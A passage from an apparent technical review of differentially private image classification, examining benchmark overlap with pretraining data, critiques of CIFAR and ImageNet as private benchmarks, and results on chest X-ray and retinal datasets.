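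The same audit found copies of 703 CIFAR-10 training images (1.4% of the training set) and 1,134 CIFAR-100 training images (2.3%) in ImageNet. If an experiment pretrains on all of ImageNet and treats CIFAR as private, its stated ε doesn't really describe how well those images are protected.

The CIFAR test sets also overlap with their own training sets. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-copies of 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images in the corresponding training sets. A ResNet-110 trained without privacy misclassified 2.9% of these 891 CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26.1% of the full test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) used a broader definition of near-duplicate and counted about 800 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

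| Test set | Where the copies are | Test images with a copy | Increase in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1.4% | 0.02 points |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 2.3% | 0.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Its own training set | 2.9% | about 0.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, stricter standard | Its own training set | 8% | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Its own training set | 8.9% | about 2.3 points |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | CLIP's training set | 12.1% | 0.6 points |
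| Country211 (photo locations) | CLIP's training set | 21.5% | 0.2 points |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the ResNet-110's error rates. Duplicate images within CIFAR probably help ordinary training more than private training, which memorizes less, so they may make the accuracy loss from privacy on CIFAR-100 look a point or two larger than it is.

"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" checked 35 test sets for images that also appear in CLIP's pretraining data. The median share of test images with a copy was 2.2%, and the copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest increase was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap. Country211 has more copies but gained less, perhaps because a copy helps most when its caption gives the right answer, and the captions of the copied photographs often don't mention where they were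 taken.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) objects that this kind of analysis assumes the copied images are otherwise like the rest of the test set. CLIP's developers had raised the same concern. In Kinetics-700, a set of video frames, many supposed copies were black frames, so accuracy on the "copies" was 20 points lower than on the rest. Such a difference in difficulty could hide a real benefit from memorization. The 2024 paper searched part of CLIP's training data and concluded that some of the model's robustness comes from similar images there. Removing duplicates would still leave images that are only similar.

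### When only the classes and sources overlap

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022; published at ICML 2024) argue in *Position* that even a perfectly cleaned benchmark can mislead. Every CIFAR-10 class is also an ImageNet class, and both datasets consist of web photographs, though those in CIFAR-10 have been shrunk. A backbone trained on ImageNet already recognizes cats and aeroplanes, so it mostly learns from the private data to recognize them at low resolution. It is hard to tell whether the network learns anything new from the private data. The results they criticize include Tramèr's own 2020 experiments with Boneh.

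Tramèr and colleagues also describe how the standard for choosing public data declined. When Abadi and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as public data for CIFAR-10 in 2016, they pointed out that the images and classes were different. Later papers used ImageNet as the public data instead, without discussing the classes it shares with CIFAR-10. The results on ImageNet itself depart further from that standard, because they treat ImageNet, which anyone may download, as "private" and JFT, which is available only inside Google, as "public".

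The choice of public data also varies so much that it's hard to compare private methods. For CIFAR-10 alone, researchers have used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each with and without labels, as well as 2,000 random ImageNet pictures and a single picture of 600 by 225 pixels. A higher score can come from a better private algorithm or from better public features. Strong features can also make a better algorithm's advantage harder to see, as with Mehta and colleagues' solver, which made much less difference on the best backbones.

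### Accuracy without any private data

The critique's best-known evidence is a zero-shot result. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest. This requires no private training images, so Tramèr and colleagues count it as ε = 0. On CIFAR-10, CLIP scores 96.2%, higher than the 94.8% that De and colleagues reached at ε = 1 by privately fine-tuning a smaller network. On ImageNet, a similar model, BASIC-L, scores 85.7%.

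Tramèr and colleagues present the ImageNet score as the state of the art, even compared with private models that have a much larger ε. This slightly overstates the result, because Mehta and colleagues' ViT-Giant reached 86.8% even at ε = 1.

A more informative comparison is between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of a linear probe trained without privacy on the same backbone. The gap is roughly the most that a private probe could add to zero-shot accuracy. The table gives both accuracies for the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, using figures from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

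| Dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe without privacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 98.0% | 1.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 87.5% | 9.6 points |
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 83.9% | 8.6 points |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 71.6% | 94.1% | 22.5 points |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 59.9% | 98.2% | 38.3 points |

With this backbone, private training has almost no room for improvement on CIFAR-10. It has more room on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the objection is weaker there. Zero-shot accuracy can be poor even when the features are good, as on EuroSAT, where CLIP's features separate the types of land almost perfectly but the text descriptions don't match the right groups.

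The label ε = 0 also assumes that CLIP's 400 million training images included no private image, and that its developers made their choices without looking at the private data. If the first assumption is false, the argument about the clinic's patient applies. On the second, CLIP's developers acknowledge that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while designing the model, and that their main collection of 27 datasets is "undeniably co-adapted" with its development. The leak through such checks is probably tiny, but it isn't zero.

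### Transfermania and Privacyland

Tramèr and colleagues describe two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represents sensitive tasks well, and a data owner can solve them using a public model with little or no private training. In "Privacyland", sensitive tasks have little in common with any public data, and models pretrained on web data may hardly help. Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet can't show which world is real, because both datasets also come from the web. They therefore want benchmarks built from data that was once sensitive but is now open to researchers, such as medical records, emails and film ratings. They also want research on private training without public data to continue in either case.

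One reply to concerns about overlap is that nobody wants to keep CIFAR-10 private, and the benchmark only illustrates a general method. Tramèr and colleagues accept this but think it makes the overlap more of a problem. A benchmark that matters only as a stand-in for sensitive data has to resemble that data in the ways that affect the result, whereas a benchmark for recognizing everyday objects can be useful in itself even if the model has seen similar objects before.

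Another reply is that many real tasks overlap with public data. A company that sorts its users' holiday photographs has private images much like those on the web, so ImageNet is quite a fair test for it. Tramèr and colleagues also cite later work in which models pretrained on ImageNet-21K and JFT came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays. They count this work as evidence for Transfermania, but note that it doesn't include a comparison with private training from scratch.

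In response, *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on tasks where zero-shot classification fails. The experiments use a ViT-B/32 version of CLIP pretrained on LAION-2B, and test it on a medical dataset and two sets of satellite images. The satellite datasets are Functional Map of the World (fMoW), with 62 classes of buildings and land use, and RESISC45, with 45 classes of landscape. The table shows the results without privacy.

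| Method | fMoW | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.6% | 56.3% |
| From scratch | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Linear probe | 42.1% | 91.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 58.2% | 93.6% |

Private training from scratch reached only about 10% accuracy on both datasets at small ε. Probes on the public features did far better, and on fMoW the private probe was nearly as accurate as the non-private one. Across all three tasks, public features raised private accuracy by up to 67 points. Besides Transfermania and Privacyland, these results suggest a third possibility, in which public data can't solve the task alone but still makes private training work.

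The benefit is probably smaller than 67 points, because Thaker and colleagues used batches of only 32 images, which probably hurt private training from scratch more than it hurt a probe. The satellite images may also be closer to the pretraining data than they seem. Thaker and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.03% of LAION-2B consists of aerial or satellite images, but that is still about 600,000 images, far more than RESISC45 contains.

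### Measuring how close two datasets are

*Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance* (Gu, Kamath and Wu, 2023) proposes a way to choose between public datasets before training, based on the idea that public data helps if it pushes a network's weights in the same directions as the private data does.

1. Take one batch of private images and one of public images, and give them random labels.
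2. Compute a separate gradient for each image, using the same network with the same weights.
3. For each batch, find the $k$ directions that capture most of the gradients.
4. Measure the angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ between the two sets of directions and combine them into one number:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sin^2 \theta_i} .$$

The distance is 0 if the two batches have the same directions, and it grows as the directions diverge. A single batch is enough because the ranking of the public datasets barely changed during training.

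They tested the distance in two settings. In the first, a method called gradient embedding perturbation uses public images throughout private training. At every step it splits the private gradient into a part that lies in the main public directions and a remainder, then clips and adds noise to each separately. For convex losses, the excess training loss is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{k\log(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon} + \frac{\sqrt{p\log(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}\,\bar d ,$$

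where $n$ is the number of private records, $p$ the number of weights and $\bar d$ a quantity that grows with the distance. With close public data only the first term matters, and it depends on the small number $k$. Distant public data brings back the dependence on the full number of weights.

In the second setting, the researchers took a pretrained network, trained a few of its weights further on a second public dataset, and then fine-tuned those weights privately. The table shows the AUROC for private training on chest X-rays (ChestX-ray14) in both settings. The networks differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

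| Extra public data | Used at every step (ResNet-152) | Used for further pretraining (ViT) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the same dataset | 69.0 | 73.0 |
| Another chest X-ray dataset | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| None | 64.9 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.8 | 70.8 |

A smaller distance went with a better score in both columns. But CIFAR-100, a badly chosen extra dataset, reduced the score in the first column to below chance and barely changed the score in the second. A pretrained network can move away from a poor starting point, while a method that relies on public directions at every step is affected by the mismatch throughout training. The second column is the relevant one for the usual practice of pretraining followed by private fine-tuning.

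Gu and colleagues also suggest measuring the distance with a tiny network of about 30,000 weights, since its rankings mostly agree with those of large networks. One exception in their results is for private images of skin lesions, where the tiny network ranks CIFAR-100 as closer than chest X-rays but the ViT ranks them the other way round. With the ViT, chest X-rays also gave the better private result, 78.7 against 77.1.

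The distance is computed from private gradients with no added noise. Gu and colleagues computed their results this way and consider the privacy leak minimal, like the leak from hyperparameter tuning. They also describe a private version, but the proof that it is accurate requires more private images as the number of weights grows.

### Can pretraining do worse than no pretraining?

Theoretical results point in opposite directions depending on how a poor match between public and private data is defined. Thaker and colleagues study linear regression with $d$ input features and assume that the best weights for every task, public or private, lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The private task can differ completely from all the public ones within that subspace, so public data alone can't solve it.

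The learner estimates the subspace from several public tasks, projects the private data onto it, and runs private regression there. Its error then depends on $k$ instead of $d$, with an added term for errors in the estimated subspace. There is also a proof that no method confined to the estimated subspace can do substantially better. In this model, public data helps by narrowing the private learner's search to a subspace, even if it doesn't contain the solution to the private task.

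Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, reach a more pessimistic result in a paper from March 2026. In their model, each image contains one of two perpendicular signals, $u_1$ or $u_2$, which identifies its class. A two-layer network learns both signals from public data without noise. The private data contains the same signals rotated by an angle $\theta$. After $T$ steps of private training, and leaving out constants, the bound on the test loss has the form

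$$e^{-cT}\,\tilde L(\theta) + \text{sampling error} + \text{privacy error},$$

where $\tilde L(\theta)$ stands for the loss of the pretrained network before private training and $c$ sets how fast private training reduces it. If $\tilde L(\theta)$ is higher than the loss of a random network, pretraining can be worse than starting from scratch.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Ignore the image background, and let $a$ be the strength with which the pretrained network responds to its own signals. The starting loss is then

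$$\tilde L(\theta) \approx \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-a\cos\theta}\big) + \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(1 + e^{a(\sin\theta - \cos\theta)}\big).$$

With $a = 5$, the loss is about 0.007 at 0° and passes 0.69, the loss from random guessing between two classes, at roughly 53°. By then, the rotated signal of one class more closely resembles what the pretrained network learned for the other class, so the network misclassifies it with high confidence and private training has to undo what the network learned in pretraining.

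This doesn't prove that pretraining ends up worse, because it compares upper bounds and the effect of the starting loss shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The other two terms don't depend on the angle. Mismatch therefore matters most when the privacy budget allows only a few steps.

Xu and Chen also tested rotation on real images. They pretrained on ordinary CIFAR-10 training images, rotated the test images, and used some of the rotated images for private fine-tuning and the rest for testing.

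| Network | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 70% | 59% | 51% | 49% |
| ResNet-18 | 91% | 66% | 43% | 37% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the mismatch grows, and the larger network loses more. It is less clear whether pretraining did harm. The small network reached 51% when fine-tuned on images rotated by 45°, and 58% when trained from scratch on unrotated images in a separate experiment. But the run from scratch could use the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, while the fine-tuning runs had only part of the 10,000 test images. A fair test would train from scratch on the same rotated images.

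In the model, harm occurs because the network still makes the predictions it learned from the public data. Private image classifiers usually get a new final layer. If that layer's weights start at zero, the initial loss equals that of uniform guessing, however badly the public classes match the private ones, so a linear probe can't start out confidently wrong. It can still do badly if the frozen features don't separate the private classes, but Thaker and colleagues' results suggest that features can separate even classes that the public data hardly represents.

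## Tests on medical images

Chest X-rays and photographs of the retina look very little like the web images that public backbones learn from, and hospitals have strong reasons to keep them private. They come much closer than CIFAR-10 to the tests that Tramèr and colleagues asked for. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because several hospitals have released large, de-identified collections. (Tramèr and colleagues also mention PatchCamelyon, another medical benchmark, as a set of skin lesions, but it actually contains lymph-node tissue.)

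### Scoring a medical classifier

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare diseases. If 5% of patients are ill, a classifier that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate. Researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve instead (AUC, also written AUROC). Pick one image at random with the disease, $x_+$, and one without it, $x_-$, and let $s$ be the score that the classifier gives an image. Leaving ties aside,

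$$\text{AUC} = 100 \cdot \Pr[\,s(x_+) > s(x_-)\,] .$$

Random scores give an AUC of 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100. An X-ray can show several conditions at once, so the classifier scores each condition separately and researchers average the AUCs. AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients, so a hospital still has to choose the score above which it considers a patient ill.

Privacy penalties in AUC points are not comparable with the accuracy penalties on ordinary photographs, because AUC and accuracy can differ a lot for the same model. For a private CIFAR-10 probe at ε = 3, Mokhtari and colleagues report 99.75 with 94.57 in brackets, apparently the AUC and the accuracy.

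### Chest X-rays with a strong backbone

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) trained private classifiers on two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert (224,000 images) and MIMIC-CXR (377,000). Their backbone was NFNet-F0, which has 72 million weights and fewer layers than NFNet-F3. They pretrained it on ImageNet-21K, then trained every layer privately.

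| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network without privacy | Best published without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 76.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 84.0 |

On CheXpert, the privacy penalty is 0.7 points at ε = 8 and 3.6 points at ε = 1. The official CheXpert test set has only 668 images, too few to measure a 0.7-point difference reliably. On MIMIC-CXR, which has about 32,000 test images, the penalties are 1.6 points at ε = 8 and 4.7 points at ε = 1.

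Keeping the penalties this small took a lot of computing. At ε = 8, private training on CheXpert made about 55 passes through the data in batches of 4,096 and took 42 hours on Google's TPU chips, compared with about one hour for ordinary training. At ε = 1, it made only about 7 passes. Even the 55-pass run used a noise multiplier of 0.91, which is in the range where Sander and colleagues found that ε rises steeply. Berrada and colleagues say that accuracy usually improves with a larger multiplier and more steps, so more computing might have reduced the penalty further.

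They also used CheXpert to show what the noise protects against. Their attacker sees the gradient that a small network computes for one X-ray at the first training step, and searches for an image that would produce the same gradient. The result looked almost identical to the patient's X-ray when the gradient was an ordinary one, but like random noise when it came from DP-SGD. For ε = 8, they calculate that an attacker who has narrowed a training image down to about 18 equally likely candidates still can't reliably pick the right one, though an attacker with fewer candidates might.

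CheXpert has about 3.5 images per patient. If a model is trained with ε = 1 per image, a patient with four X-rays gets a weaker guarantee of ε = 4.

Berrada and colleagues never trained a network from scratch on the X-rays, a gap that Tramèr and colleagues also noted. The results show that a network pretrained on photographs can classify X-rays well under differential privacy, but they don't show how much of its accuracy comes from the pretraining.

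Berrada and colleagues also pretrained networks on JFT-4B, but used them only for ImageNet and Places-365. On Places-365 at ε = 8, NFNet-F3 reached 56.6% accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-21K and only 58.2% after pretraining on JFT-4B, which is nearly 300 times as large.

### With and without public images

Mokhtari and colleagues ran the missing comparison, though with a weaker backbone. They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 from random weights and from ImageNet weights, and compared both versions with handcrafted ScatterNet features and frozen CLIP backbones.

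The tests used CheXpert and EyePACS. EyePACS is a collection of retinal photographs for grading diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Each photograph has one of five grades, from 0 (no disease) to 4. The collection has 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images. Most other public sets of retinal photographs have fewer than 100 images, too few for private training.

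The table gives AUCs averaged over three runs. For OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, pretrained on LAION-2B, only the layers on top were trainable.

| Network or features | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 8 | CheXpert, no privacy | EyePACS, ε = 1 | EyePACS, ε = 8 | EyePACS, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet, linear layer | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| ScatterNet, small network | 78.2 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
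| Wide-ResNet, from scratch | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Wide-ResNet from ImageNet, last layer | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| Wide-ResNet from ImageNet, all layers | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| ViT-G/14, linear layer | 77.3 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| ViT-G/14, two layers | 80.6 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 65.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

On CheXpert, a linear probe on ImageNet features does worse than one on handcrafted wavelet features, scoring 75.0 against 77.4 at ε = 1. The gap is slightly larger without privacy, so noise is not the cause. The frozen ImageNet features carry less information about X-rays, and they do worse even than the same network trained privately from scratch. On EyePACS, however, the ImageNet features beat the handcrafted ones by 8 points.

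The wavelet features also do well on CheXpert despite their number. For an image 224 pixels wide, the ScatterNet can produce about 762,000 features, compared with 640 from the Wide-ResNet. Private training at ε = 1 lowers the score of a linear layer on the ScatterNet features by only 1.5 points, which is more evidence that the number of noisy weights is a poor guide to how much privacy hurts performance.

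At ε = 8, fine-tuning all layers of an ImageNet-pretrained model beats training from scratch by 3.9 points on CheXpert and 23.1 on EyePACS. At ε = 1, the gains are 1.6 and 13.9 points. Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that public pretraining helps more when ε is larger. Mehta and colleagues found the opposite for frozen features on ordinary photographs, where better pretraining helped most at small ε. Full fine-tuning has to adapt the features to medical images using noisy gradients, which may carry too little signal when ε is very small.

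### The penalties on CheXpert and EyePACS

Pretraining raised private AUC on both datasets, but it didn't always reduce the privacy penalty. The figures below compare the Wide-ResNet trained from scratch with full fine-tuning from ImageNet weights.

Since a weak model has little to lose, it helps to ask what share of a model's lead over random guessing disappears:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{no privacy}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{private}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{no privacy}} - 50} .$$

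| Dataset | ε | Penalty from scratch | Penalty from ImageNet | Share lost from scratch | Share lost from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 1 | 10.4 points | 9.2 points | 28% | 24% |
| CheXpert | 8 | 8.6 points | 5.0 points | 23% | 13% |
| EyePACS | 1 | 6.5 points | 14.3 points | 54% | 42% |
| EyePACS | 8 | 4.3 points | 2.8 points | 36% | 8% |

CheXpert at ε = 8 is the clearest case of pretraining reducing the drop in performance caused by private training. Without privacy, the ImageNet weights raise the score only from 87.3 to 87.6, since the dataset is large enough to train the network from scratch. With privacy, they add almost 4 points, which cuts the drop from 8.6 points to 5.0.

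On EyePACS at ε = 1, pretraining raises private AUC from 55.5 to 69.3, but it also more than doubles the AUC lost to privacy, from 6.5 to 14.3 points. The network trained from scratch reaches only 62.0 without privacy, so it can lose at most 12 points before falling to chance (an AUC of 50). The pretrained network reaches 83.6, so it can lose far more. As a share of the margin above chance, the loss is smaller with pretraining in all four cases.

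Results on EyePACS also depend steeply on the privacy budget. The score for full fine-tuning rises from 69.3 at ε = 1 to 79.2 at ε = 3, then gains less than 2 points by ε = 8. EyePACS has about a sixth as many training images as CheXpert, so twenty passes in batches of 1,024 take about 690 steps, compared with 4,400 on CheXpert. Each image also enters a larger share of the batches, so the same ε requires more noise per step.

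### No useful zero-shot shortcut

CLIP has strong zero-shot results on CIFAR-10 but does poorly on these medical datasets. ViT-G/14 gets a zero-shot AUC of 59.1 on CheXpert and 50.7 on EyePACS, the latter close to chance. On CheXpert, even private training from scratch at ε = 1 scores almost 18 points higher.

Mokhtari and colleagues compare these scores with a zero-shot "accuracy" of 99.75% for the same model on CIFAR-10. That number is probably also an AUC, which would make the comparison fair but the word "accuracy" wrong. They also compare the Wide-ResNet's 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its AUCs on the medical datasets, which mixes two different measures.

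The features are useful here, as on EuroSAT. With two trained layers, frozen ViT-G/14 features reach 80.6 on CheXpert at ε = 1, the best result in the table at that budget. At ε = 8, privacy barely lowers their score, but the score is only about 82 even without privacy. On EyePACS at ε = 8, frozen ViT-G/14 features score far below a fully fine-tuned Wide-ResNet, although the transformer is much larger and was pretrained on over a thousand times as many images.

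### How far to trust these comparisons

The Wide-ResNet learned its features from ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, but the medical images it classified were 224 pixels wide. Early diabetic retinopathy can appear as tiny red spots, and pneumonia as a faint shadow. Pretraining at a higher resolution might produce better features for detecting such details, so the linear probe's poor results on CheXpert are not good evidence against ImageNet features in general.

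Mokhtari and colleagues also did little tuning. In their main runs, they searched only for the clipping length and kept the learning rate, batch size and number of passes the same for every model. Rehn and colleagues later found that the best settings vary with the dataset, backbone and privacy budget, so fixed settings can favour some models over others.

The non-private baselines are also well below the best known results, 87.6 against 93.7 on CheXpert and 83.6 against 95.1 on EyePACS. The 95.1 comes from work on detecting diabetic retinopathy, which may be an easier task than telling five grades apart. Still, a hospital that could have trained a much better non-private model would lose more performance by training privately than these comparisons show.

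In a further test on EyePACS at ε = 3, normalizing the ViT-G/14 features raised a linear probe's score from 66.5 to 72.0. The main ViT-G/14 results omit this step, but the EyePACS results for the ScatterNet's small network include it, so comparing the two makes ViT-G/14 look weaker than it is.

Larger batches and augmented copies of each image, two other improvements from De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe, helped most models on CheXpert but generally not on EyePACS. Training was fixed at 20 passes over the data, so raising the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 left only about 170 steps on EyePACS, which may be too few.

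After this tuning, a small network on ScatterNet features reached 82.2 on CheXpert at ε = 3. The best ViT-G/14 probe reached 82.0, a difference within the variation between runs. Pretraining on two billion web images therefore gave no clear advantage over ScatterNet's fixed filters. Compared with a linear layer on ScatterNet features, Tang and colleagues' synthetic pretraining did slightly worse on CheXpert and slightly better on EyePACS.

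Berrada and colleagues still reached 86.3 at ε = 1, well above any of these results. Their backbone was pretrained on more and larger images and had no batch normalization to replace. They also used larger batches and adjusted the number of training steps to the privacy budget. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from better pretraining and how much from better private training.

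### Starting from other X-rays

A hospital could also start from weights that suit its kind of image. *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compared such weights with ImageNet and DINOv3 weights. A revised version, titled *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, adds more starting weights and new training runs.

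The revised study trains every layer of ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network with 49.5 million weights, on five chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain, Germany and Vietnam. The task is to detect five findings: collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumonia, and nothing abnormal. The table gives AUCs averaged over the five datasets for a privacy budget of at most 1.

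| Starting weights | Without privacy | ε ≤ 1 | Privacy penalty | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.9 | 52.1 | 11.8 points | 85% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 | 17.8 points | 51% |
| DINOv3, without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 | 12.5 points | 35% |
| MIMIC-CXR, with labels | 87.1 | 82.1 | 5.0 points | 14% |

As on EyePACS, privacy lowers performance less for the network trained from scratch than for the one starting from ImageNet weights, but only because the network trained from scratch performed poorly even without privacy. At ε ≤ 1 it performs close to chance, and ImageNet weights add almost 15 points. Pretraining on ordinary photographs therefore helps with private X-ray classification, but pretraining on X-rays helps much more. The MIMIC-CXR weights lead the ImageNet weights by 15.3 points with privacy, compared with only 2.5 without it.

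X-ray weights had their largest advantage on the smallest dataset, VinDr-CXR (12,000 training images), where they reached 90.5, 31 points ahead of ImageNet weights. On PadChest, with about 80,000 training images, they led by just under 10 points. DINOv3 led ImageNet weights by less than a point on PadChest but by an average of 6.4 points across all five datasets, so the PadChest result understates how much self-supervised pretraining can help.

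Several differences besides the type of image favour the MIMIC-CXR weights. The MIMIC-CXR network had already learned to recognize the same five findings and kept its trained final layer, while the ImageNet and DINOv3 networks started with a random one. Some MIMIC-CXR runs performed best after a single pass through the private data and got worse with further private training. The MIMIC-CXR runs also used half the learning rate of the others, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the weights. A hospital looking for a condition that the public X-rays don't label would probably gain less from these weights.

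In the strictest privacy range, the ImageNet figure for VinDr-CXR also fell between versions of the study, from 71.4 in January to an implied value of about 59 in the revision. The revision used 12,000 training images instead of 15,000, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The X-ray weights scored about 90 both times. ImageNet weights therefore seem much more sensitive to the details of private training than the X-ray weights, and their average disadvantage of 15 points is only a rough estimate.

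Weights pretrained on other X-rays don't suit every hospital equally well. In another test, the researchers trained the network on four of the datasets and tested it on the fifth. At ε ≤ 1, the MIMIC-CXR weights averaged 76.5 on the unseen dataset, compared with 67.3 for DINOv3 and 62.9 for ImageNet. But when the unseen dataset was UKA-CXR, mostly from intensive care in a German hospital, the ImageNet weights scored slightly higher than the MIMIC-CXR weights, 67.4 to 66.2. The MIMIC-CXR images come from emergency patients, so the clinical setting seems to matter too.

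### A weak final layer on good features

*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, from the same research group, examined where in the network accuracy is lost. The researchers trained a whole ConvNeXt-Small privately on PadChest, froze its features, and then trained a new linear probe on them without privacy.

| Starting weights | ε | Private model | Fresh probe on its features | Gap |
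|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 74.5 | 82.5 | 8.0 points |
| DINOv3 | 0.7 | 75.6 | 81.6 | 6.1 points |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.7 | 83.9 | 87.2 | 3.4 points |

With ordinary training, the gap from ImageNet weights was practically zero. Under differential privacy, it was largest for pneumonia, at over 10 points. The features still separated the findings fairly well, but the final layer made poor use of them. This fits the idea that clipping all layers together leaves a new final layer with too little signal.

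On PadChest, the private MIMIC-CXR model leads the private ImageNet model by 9.4 points, but by only 4.7 with fresh probes. About half of the advantage of X-ray pretraining may therefore come from the final layer rather than from better features.

Probing the ImageNet features before private training would have made the experiment more informative. If that probe also scored about 82, private training would have added nothing to the features. The study instead measured how far the features moved from their starting point and how many directions they spread over, but neither measure tracked the AUC across datasets and starting weights.

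A hospital can't use the 82.5 as it stands, because the researchers trained the fresh probe without privacy protection. Retraining the final layer privately would use more of the privacy budget, and the study leaves measuring the effect to future work. The effect may be small, since a private probe on the Wide-ResNet features in Mokhtari and colleagues' tests lost only about a point on CheXpert at ε = 1. The study's ε values are also probably too low, because they count privacy loss only up to the best checkpoint. The researchers chose that checkpoint after seeing the whole run, so the guarantee should cover the whole run.

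Training fewer weights from the start also avoids much of the loss. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that training only the final layer beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 12 private configurations, and by an average of 2.1 points across all 12. LoRA did better still. Starting from MIMIC-CXR weights, it reached 92.5 on VinDr-CXR and 81.0 on CheXpert at ε ≤ 1. These scores are 1.8 and 2.5 points below full fine-tuning without privacy, which is about half the loss from full private fine-tuning.

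Berrada and colleagues found the opposite on their X-rays, where training all layers did much better than training only the last one. Batch size may explain the disagreement, since they used batches of 4,096 and the PadChest experiments used an average of 128. With a similar noise multiplier, the smaller batches make the noise in each averaged gradient 32 times as large, though taking more training steps averages out some of it. Full fine-tuning from ImageNet weights may therefore suit a hospital with ample computing power, while one with a single GPU would do better to train an adapter or the final layer.

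### Differences between groups of patients

Clipping limits what a network can learn from any one image, so it could reduce accuracy most for small groups of patients. In earlier experiments on photographs of faces, privately trained networks had accuracy gaps of about 12 to 20 percentage points.

Berrada and colleagues tested whether private training widens performance gaps between patient groups on MIMIC-CXR. They trained 20 private and 20 non-private networks and compared the AUC for each group with the AUC for all patients. The groups covered age, sex, race, type of insurance, and combinations such as older women. At ε = 8, private training did not consistently widen the gaps, even for small groups, though their results varied more. They found the same pattern on CheXpert for age and sex. On MIMIC-CXR, however, the largest gaps grew as ε fell from 8 to 0.5.

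Poor models can also have small gaps between groups. In the five-dataset study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, networks trained from scratch had the smallest gap between the best and worst age groups at ε ≤ 1, at 3.6 points, because they performed poorly for all ages. Their worst group had an average AUC of 49.8. With MIMIC-CXR weights, the gap was 4.4 points, but the worst group scored 78.2. With ImageNet weights, the gap was 6.2 points and the worst group scored 61.3.

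Patients aged 70 and over had the lowest average score with every pretrained starting point. Private training reduced the lowest-scoring group's AUC by 5.9 points when it started from MIMIC-CXR weights, compared with 17.7 points from ImageNet weights. Good starting weights therefore help the lowest-scoring patients in absolute terms, although the gaps between groups barely change.

Private training may reduce accuracy more for rare conditions than for small groups of patients. Berrada and colleagues removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, leaving about 500, and trained a network from scratch at ε = 8. It was about 75% accurate overall but never labelled an image as a cat. Pretraining might reduce the number of examples a private network needs, but the researchers did not repeat the test with a pretrained backbone or a rare disease.

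## The privacy of the pretraining images, and ways to do without them

In the five-dataset X-ray study, the starting weights whose performance dropped least under private training came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of other patients' X-rays. DP-SGD protected the patients in the new dataset but not those in MIMIC-CXR, because the network had learned from MIMIC-CXR's images without clipping or noise. The people in ImageNet, JFT or LAION are likewise unprotected when a data owner fine-tunes a backbone pretrained on those collections. Bao and Bindschaedler point out that pretraining images should help more the more closely they resemble the private ones, but that this resemblance also makes it harder to believe they aren't sensitive.

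### Publicly accessible images can be sensitive

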